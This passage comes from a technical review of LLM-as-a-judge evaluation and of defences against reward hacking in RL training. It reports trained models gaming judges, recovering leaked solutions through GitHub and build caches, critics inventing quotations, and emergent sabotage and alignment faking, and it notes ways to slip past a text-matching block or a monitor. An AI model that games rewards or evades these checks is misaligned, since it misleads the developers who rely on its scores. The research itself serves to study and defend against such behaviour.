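A different correction doesn't need the two error rates. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for scientists who have a few measurements and many machine predictions. Applied to a judge, the estimate is

(judge's mean on N unlabelled answers) + (mean of human label minus judge's verdict on n labelled answers)

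For the second model, the judge's mean is 76.5% and its verdicts are on average 21.5 points too high, so the estimate is 55%. This method also fails with old labels from the first model, because the judge's verdicts there were only 10 points too high, and subtracting 10 would leave the second model at 66.5%.

The variance of the estimate is

Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

With human labels alone, the variance of the estimate is Var(human) / n. Judge verdicts cost little, so N can be large, which makes the first term small. The method then needs fewer human labels if the differences between human and judge vary less than the human labels do.

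With a poor judge they may vary more, so a refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

(mean human label) + λ × (judge's mean on unlabelled answers − judge's mean on labelled answers)

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any fixed weight on the judge's verdicts leaves the estimate unbiased, even if the judge is biased. The best weight depends on how closely the verdicts track the human labels. If the verdicts don't track the labels at all, the best weight is zero and the estimate is just the human average.

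The table shows the 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the two models in the example. Each model has 200 randomly chosen answers with human labels and 2,000 others with only the judge's verdict.

| Method | First model | Second model (pleases the judge) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.9 |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | ±11.5 | ±19.4 |
| Prediction-powered, full weight | ±6.7 | ±7.5 |
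| Prediction-powered, best weight | ±5.8 | ±6.5 |

With the best weight, adding the judge's verdicts to 200 labels gives the precision of about 270 labels for the first model but only about 225 for the second. Fresh labels remove the bias that gaming causes, but they can't restore the information the judge's verdicts have lost.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that in large samples prediction-powered inference is at least as precise as the sensitivity and specificity formula, and that the best-weighted version is the most precise of all. They also estimated Claude Opus 4's win rate against three other models from Chatbot Arena votes, using 10% of the votes as labels and either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the best-weighted version and 76 to 96 points wide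 with the formula, which makes the formula's intervals nearly useless. But each estimate used only 40 to 50 human votes, and those votes alone would have given an interval roughly 25 points wide. The judges therefore seem to have saved no labels in this test.

Lee and colleagues prefer the older formula because prediction-powered inference can be biased if the labelled set contains a different share of good answers from the test set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same weakness in its own method, which converts judge scores into expected human labels. When the two sets' shares of good answers differed widely, its estimates were off by up to 14 points, while the formula's average error stayed below one point. An evaluator can avoid this bias by drawing the labelled answers at random from the answers being scored. This also corrects for gaming of the judge, so the formula's advantage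 matters mainly to evaluators who must reuse old labels.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in the estimate and can let those rates vary between kinds of output.

### Each model needs its own labels

A judge's error rates can differ between the models it marks, even when nobody has gamed the judge. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had judges mark answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark whose answer key gives the true accuracy. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

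| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Formula, one calibration for both models | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Formula, separate calibrations | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibrations | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

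In biology, the shared calibration turned a small lead for Gemma into a very large one for Qwen, and nothing about the interval indicated a problem. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. With the formula, calibrating separately for each model took twice as many labels and still produced an interval too wide to use.

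The PPI++ estimate had the right direction but overstated the lead. The method is unbiased over repeated random samples, so much of the error probably came from which questions happened to be labeled. With a judge this poor, the estimate depends almost entirely on the labeled questions.

Fiedler proposes checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a comparison. This check can miss a problem. In the maths results, the interval for the difference in J included zero, so the check showed no clear difference between the models, yet the shared calibration still gave Qwen a false lead.

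### Why a judge can at best halve the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased statistical correction can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half.

The proof has two steps. The first shows that no unbiased method beats best-weighted prediction-powered inference, and that this method multiplies the value of each label by at most

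1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true labels. The second shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model.

For example, a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and the judge gives the wrong verdict on 100. At best, the judge catches all 100 wrong answers and its only mistakes are rejections of right ones. It then rejects 200 answers, only half of which are wrong, so ρ² is 0.44 and 100 labels are worth 180. If the judge's mistakes are split evenly between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones, ρ² falls to 0.20 and 100 labels are worth only 125.

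A judge's agreement rate doesn't show how many labels it will save. A judge that matches the truth 90% of the time may save none, because even random verdicts can match it that often if nearly all the answers are right.

The most important assumption is that judging is as hard as doing the task. When judging is easier, the judge can be more accurate than the model, and the limit rises. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, each label can be worth up to four. The theorem also assumes right-or-wrong scores and labels chosen at random. For judges that give a probability instead of a yes or no, Dorner and colleagues proved the same limit only for prediction-powered inference. Better ways of choosing labels, such as sampling separately from different groups of questions, might help somewhat, but in their tests these rarely beat the factor of two for the strongest models.

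In practice the savings were usually smaller. On MMLU, with yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, it came close to two for some models but never reached it.

The same paper shows how badly uncorrected scores can fail for models better than the judge. Suppose the judge's own answers to a set of yes-or-no questions serve as the answer key, and every model tested is right wherever the judge is right. A model can then improve only by correcting the judge's mistakes, but it loses a mark for each correction, so the judge ranks the models in the reverse of their true order.

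### Do more judges help?

Panels of judges appeal to evaluators because a majority vote of nine independent judges, each right 70% of the time, would be right 90% of the time. In the study of Qwen3 and MiniMax judges, both repeated votes and juries of different models did worse than independence would predict. A later experiment measured how far a panel falls short of that prediction.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine judges from seven model families. On 1,000 pairs of sentences, each judge decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority choice of 100 people. The judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time. If they had made errors independently at the same rates, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

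To express the loss, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.39, the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google recommends running at least two models on the same output to spot problems. Disagreement between the models is a useful warning, but Kohli's result means that agreement is much weaker evidence that a verdict is right.

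The ambiguity of some items, which leads any group of voters to make the same errors, can't explain most of the correlation. By Kohli's estimate, human votes on the same items were equivalent to 5.8 independent votes. The panel was also equivalent to only 2.0 independent votes on RewardBench, whose labels don't depend on a poll.

Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much either. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39 between model families and 0.44 within them, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Kohli cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found a similar pattern across more than 350 models. On some benchmarks, models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time. Weighting the judges by accuracy, or estimating each one's typical errors, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

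The best single judge matched the panel on the sentence pairs (71.8%) and beat it on RewardBench, 95.5% to 92.7%. But an evaluator needs human labels to find out which judge is best. The panel beat the average judge, so it is a reasonable hedge for an evaluator without labels. An evaluator who has them can use the panel's vote as the verdict in prediction-powered inference, which corrects for errors the judges share as well as those they don't.

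### What to report

Several groups have published checklists for judged scores. Fiedler's covers the statistics, while *LLJ Cards* (2026) concentrates on describing the judge and *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) on how evaluators combine individual scores. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) adds that authors should state whether a model graded other models' outputs or labelled data that people had written. Taken together, they ask for:

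- the judge's name, version, settings and date of access, the full prompt, and how its verdicts became the final score
- whether the score is raw or corrected, and by which method
- how many human labels the correction used, and whether they came from each model's own answers
- sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, with intervals, and the difference in J for any comparison
- a margin of error for the score, with a note of which sources of uncertainty it includes
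- for pairwise judging, how ties were counted and how much the order of the answers mattered
- the full distribution of scores, and how well a simple predictor, such as one based on word choice, would have done
- a repeat of the result on new data, if anyone adjusted the judge after seeing its scores

A report that gave only pass rates would show 70% and 76.5% for the two models in the example. A fuller report would add J (0.5 for the first model and 0.3 for the second) and the corrected scores, which are 60% ± 5.8 and 55% ± 6.5 with 200 labels per model. If the two samples are independent, the first model leads by 5 points, with a margin of error of about 9, so the evaluator can't yet tell which model is better. Telling them apart would take more than 600 labels per model.

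## How can judges and environments be made harder to game?

Developers can protect the individual rewards used in training by giving the judge better information, limiting how strongly training optimizes for the score, closing shortcuts in the environment, or changing what the model learns when a hack succeeds. Statistical corrections can't repair these individual rewards.

### Information that only the judge sees

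A judge that sees only a question and an answer has to rely partly on how convincing the answer looks. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) also gave the judge a source document and a rubric to check the answer against. The model gpt-oss-120b turned about 100,000 scientific and technical documents from a US government collection into questions, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 weighted criteria. Llama-3.1-8B, the model being trained, answered without seeing the document. The judge, which was the smaller gpt-oss-20b, then marked the answer.

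Splitting the mark into criteria can also reduce noise. If the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the error variance of the overall mark is that of a single criterion divided by

effective criteria = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Five criteria with weights of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give 64 / 20 = 3.2 effective criteria, compared with 5 if the weights were equal. Errors common to all the criteria don't average out, and the judges in Feuer and colleagues' study barely distinguished between criteria.

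After training with GRPO, the policy earned 71.7% of the available marks on held-out questions, up from 26.1%. A version fine-tuned on example answers earned 41.8%. However, gpt-oss-20b assigned both the training rewards and all these marks. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that no human or second judge checked the marks, so they can't rule out that the policy learned to tailor its answers to this judge.

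Tricks that work on a judge may carry over to new questions more easily than real skills do, so testing on new questions doesn't settle whether a model is gaming the judge. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on maths problems, the gap in rewards between training problems and new ones was smaller with an LLM judge than with an answer key. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, while mathematical skills are more specific.

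Benchmarks with answer keys give better evidence. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options each, the rubric-trained policy's score rose from 25.2% to 33.9%. It gained 2.8 points on a maths benchmark and 0.9 on GSM8K. The original model's GPQA score was no better than guessing, so some of the GPQA gain may come from handling the multiple-choice format better. The experiment had only one training run and no comparison run in which the judge lacked the hidden documents, so their contribution is unknown.

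A reference answer is a simpler form of private information. It helps a judge reject plausible mistakes, but Zhao and colleagues' judges had the correct answer and still accepted a lone colon as an answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, tested the effect of giving a reference solution to a judge that inspects coding tasks before training. The judge got better at telling whether a task's tests matched its instructions, and its score rose from 78.7 to 81.2 on a scale that combines precision and recall. It got slightly worse at telling whether the instructions were clear (92.3 to 90.8).

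A judge can also gather its own evidence by running the work. When the Qwen team rewarded web pages using judges that read the code and looked at screenshots, policies raised their scores by writing longer and longer code. The team then built a judge that plans clicks and keystrokes, has a browser carry them out, and scores recordings of the result. With this judge, the code stayed about the same length and the policy scored higher on test tasks.

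To judge complete programs, the team used an agent, which made some unexpected mistakes. It sometimes repaired the program before marking it, or ran the program's own tests instead of writing new ones. It also excused failures by arguing that the program's behaviour was acceptable. Better instructions raised the share of tasks on which it picked the best of up to four programs from 57.9% to 67.4%. Even more detailed instructions, with long lists of forbidden commands, lowered the share to 59.6%. Part of that drop may be chance, since there were only 104 tasks, but most of the team's other measures fell too.

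### Several reward models

Developers can train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores as the reward. Suppose three reward models score an honest answer 6, 7 and 7, and a padded answer 9, 8 and 5. The padded answer has a higher average (7.3 against 6.7) but a lower minimum (5 against 6), so the honest answer gets the higher reward. The method fails when all the models overrate padding, which is likely if they learned from similar data.

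A panel of judges from different model families only partly protects against gaming, because the judges share many errors. Repeated votes from one judge offer even less protection. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes for every answer, and their policy still learned to exploit the judge.

### Training a critic alongside the policy

In debate training, a second player earns reward by exposing the first player's mistakes. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a single model to play both roles. It writes a solution to a maths problem as the solver, then a short critique of that solution as the critic. A weaker judge, which doesn't change during training, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes favour the solver, the solver's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. A trick therefore earns the solver a high reward only if the critic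 can't persuade the judge to reject the solution.

The policy was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The policy started out solving slightly fewer than the judge but soon passed it. The researchers compared debate with training on the judge's verdict alone and with training on the answer key. For debate and verdict-only training, they used the key only to measure accuracy.

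| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed 45% of the gap between the judge and the answer key. The researchers' statistics overstate the certainty of the two-point gain because they treat several answers to the same problem as independent. The difference was larger after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became a worse guide to correctness. Accuracy stayed close to its peak for many more steps with a critic.

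The transcripts show how the judge failed. The solver trained without a critic began inserting comments that imitated the judge or an opponent. These appeared in about 90% of its answers 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The solver trained with a critic didn't develop the habit of inserting such comments, although it still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

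But the critic can exploit the judge too. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also cite a study by Wells and colleagues in which debate made the solver more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

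The critic's instructions had little effect once training began. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely did, because doing so earned no reward. The researchers also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations from the solution, and the judge often accepted them. When the solver could reply to the critique, accuracy recovered almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

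Some simpler changes didn't help. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the better one led to faster hacking than scoring each solution separately. Using a critic that didn't learn alongside the solver worked no better than using none. Training with debate is slower, because half of each batch goes to the critic and the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable. The experiments covered only maths, where a critic can point to a definite error. On questions of taste or values, it may be much harder for a judge to tell a sound objection from a merely persuasive one.

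### Limiting the optimiser

A KL penalty leaves the judge alone and makes it costly for the policy to move away from its starting point. Training then maximises

expected reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. In theory, the best policy under this rule multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

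Suppose an exploit earns 0.9, an honest answer earns 0.5, and the starting model writes one exploit for every 1,000 honest answers. With a penalty weight of β = 0.2, the exploit becomes e^(0.4/0.2) = 7.4 times as common relative to honest answers, so it stays rare. With β = 0.01, the value that Bhattarai and colleagues used, the factor is e^40, or more than 10^17, and nearly all answers become exploits if training runs long enough. A penalty strong enough to keep the exploit rare would also limit honest improvements, because its effect depends only on how far the policy moves and how much reward the policy gains.

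In practice the penalty mostly delays gaming. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that it affected the gold score much as stopping training earlier did. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with LLM judges, it didn't prevent the gold score from collapsing.

Some recent studies drop the KL penalty altogether. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, trained models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters without one, using a frozen copy of the original policy as the judge. They limited only how much a single update could gain from changing the policy. Dropping the penalty saves the memory and computation needed for a reference copy. Another common argument for dropping it is that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. This argument is most convincing when an exact check supplies the reward, because moving further then carries less risk of exploiting errors.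 With an LLM judge, dropping the penalty removes a safeguard against that risk, though often a weak one.

Early stopping requires no extra computation, but the developer has to know when to stop. Kenton and colleagues point out that this requires trusted labels, which are missing in the tasks where developers need an LLM judge. A small set of human labels can reveal that performance has collapsed but is usually too noisy to show precisely when it peaked.

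Developers can also cap the reward so that a policy gains nothing by raising the judge's score past a threshold. In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained agents on several kinds of work at once. For the office tasks, they counted any score of 0.70 or more as 1 and left lower scores unchanged. This strengthened the incentive just below the threshold, where moving from 0.69 to 0.70 raised the reward by 0.31.

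The LLM grading in these office tasks was also too lenient about invalid tool calls, which contributed to repeated collapses in the reward. The researchers added stricter checks, shortened the runs, and ended any run that made a malformed call, giving it zero reward. Training then stayed stable for the next 100 steps, but the effect of each change is unclear because they were made together. Bhattarai and colleagues likewise gave zero reward whenever a program couldn't read the judge's verdict. Otherwise, a policy might have gained reward from answers that disrupted the judge's output.

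### Closing routes in the environment

Coding environments need separate defences against tampering with the tests and against copying a leaked solution, and *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes both.

To prevent tampering, the evaluator can take only the agent's changes to the source code, apply them to a clean copy of the project, and run tests that the agent can't alter. Other files, background processes and edited tests from the agent's workspace then don't affect the reward. Hiding some of the tests also prevents the agent from writing code that handles only the cases it can see.

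None of this stops copying, because a copied solution is usually correct and passes every test. To prevent copying, the evaluator has to remove the solution from the environment. *One to More, More to One* describes resetting the project to the version before the fix and deleting other branches, later version labels, links to online copies, and leftover data that an agent could use to recover the fix. Earlier version labels stay because some projects need them to build.

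Agents may learn to recover what was removed from a training environment, even after a thorough clean-up. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers had removed the branches, version labels and links to online copies from each project. Later in training, agents reconnected their local copies to GitHub or downloaded the project again. The developers couldn't cut off internet access because agents needed it to install packages and read documentation. Instead, they blocked any command that contained both a link to the project and a word such as "git" or "curl", and told the agent that the action was prohibited.

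The developers inspected runs by hand and concluded that this effectively eliminated the hacking, but they report no rate. An agent could still get around a rule that matches text, for example by assembling the link from separate pieces or finding the same code in a package it is allowed to install.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found leaks of that second kind in an environment where agents add features to existing software. The finished code was still present in build folders, package archives and software caches. During an early stage of training, agents exploited such leaks in 12.3% of all runs, but in 42.8% of the runs that earned any reward. On about 83% of the tasks, agents had failed all eight initial attempts. Copying therefore supplied much of the reward on tasks where honest attempts rarely earned any. The researchers removed the leaks they had identified and protected the test files.

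Broken tasks create a similar incentive. If the instructions leave out something that the tests require, honest attempts fail and a shortcut may be the only way to earn a reward. *The Verification Horizon* found that low-quality tasks were much more common among tasks a model never solved. Filtering them out improved later scores on two of three coding benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

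### Updating the checks as the policy changes

A policy can find new exploits during training, so developers can update the judge during training too. They sample the policy's latest outputs, label them using a more trusted source, retrain the judge or revise its instructions, and continue training. Singh, Xu and colleagues found that their judges did better on strong models' answers after training on such answers, which supports this approach. The updates have to be frequent because a policy can soon switch to another exploit, as Lyu and colleagues found. The labels also have to come from a source the policy hasn't already fooled, or the retrained judge will learn to accept the exploit.

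The Qwen team tried a version of this with a monitor for coding agents. It had already removed later changes from the project histories and turned off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. Agents still retrieved material revealing the solution in 4.3% of training runs. Those runs passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% overall, so the material seemed to help agents pass.

The monitor checks each run for a list of suspicious patterns, such as opening the original fix online, and reduces the reward when it finds one. After each stage of training, a reviewing agent reads recent runs, especially those that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds new tricks to the list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench.

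| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, no suspicious pattern | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed, with a suspicious pattern | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The ordinary pass rate fell by almost eight points while the clean pass rate rose by 20. A developer who looked only at the ordinary pass rate would have concluded that the monitor made the model worse.

However, the monitor that shaped the rewards also counted the hacks, so a policy that learned to copy solutions without triggering any of its patterns would appear in the table as a legitimate success. The updates make this less likely, but only an audit by a separate method could measure how often it happened.

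*The Verification Horizon* concludes from this and other experiments that no fixed reward function stays effective as a policy becomes more capable. It argues that a good verifier must be cheap enough for training, reflect what the user wants, and withstand optimisation. By its account, existing verifiers usually meet only two of these requirements. Unit tests, for example, are cheap and fairly robust but cover only part of what a user wants. LLM judges cover more but are easier to exploit, and expert reviewers are too expensive to use at scale.

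The team's experiments support this for open-ended coding work, but they come from one company and can't establish it for every task. An exact answer key for a maths problem may keep working however capable the policy becomes. For most agent tasks, a mixture of checks is more realistic. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of agents that operate graphical interfaces are also combining several kinds of reward, because the reliable ones are hard to scale. Developers still need a rule for when the checks disagree. If the reward is a weighted sum, a high score from an easily fooled judge can make up for a failed test. Requiring the tests to pass first prevents this.

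### Changing what the model learns from a hack

Some hacks will probably get past every check, and rewarding them can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a model about hacks and then trained it on real Anthropic coding environments where those hacks worked. The model learned to hack, but it also tried to sabotage code, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be aligned, none of which the training had rewarded. Standard safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in similar chats, but it still misbehaved in agent tasks.

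Inoculation prompting, one of the remedies tested, changes the training instructions to present hacking as acceptable. The idea is that a model that hacks with permission doesn't learn to see itself as breaking rules, so hacking is less likely to lead to sabotage or deception. In the experiments, the model still learned to hack but did not develop the wider misbehaviour. Inoculation prompting therefore doesn't make the score more accurate, and developers still need the other methods to make the model do the task. Preventing the hacks and using more varied safety training also worked against the wider misbehaviour.

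Penalising a model for suspicious reasoning is riskier, because it can teach the model to hide the reasoning and keep the behaviour.

### Cost and strength of evidence

| Method | Main extra cost | Models tested | How researchers checked the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden documents and rubrics (Bhattarai and colleagues) | Writing the rubrics, longer judge prompts | 8B | Same judge, plus answer keys on other benchmarks |
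| Debate (Kenton and colleagues) | Slower training, balancing the two players | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Answer key |
| KL penalty (Liu and colleagues) | A reference copy of the model | 4B to 8B | Stronger LLM judge |
| Blocking commands (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*) | Very little | 80B, 3B active | Inspection by hand, no rate |
| Updated monitor (*The Verification Horizon*) | Reviewing runs throughout training | Qwen-Turbo | The monitor itself |

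Fixing the environment is the obvious first step. It requires few resources compared with training, and deleting a leaked solution prevents any model, however capable, from using it. The published evidence for such fixes is mostly before-and-after description, but a developer can easily check a fix by searching the environment for the solution and trying to tamper with the tests.

Debate has the best evidence of any method for protecting an LLM judge, because its results were checked against an answer key not used in training. It is also among the most expensive methods to run, and its main advantage, a stable peak in performance, may not carry over to tasks without an answer key.

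The rubric and KL results come from models with at most 8 billion parameters. The same safeguards might fail with a larger policy, which may find exploits that these models couldn't. The studies also used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the methods. A direct comparison would require training the same policy with each safeguard, using the same amount of compute, and scoring every checkpoint with human labels or an answer key that none of the safeguards had used.
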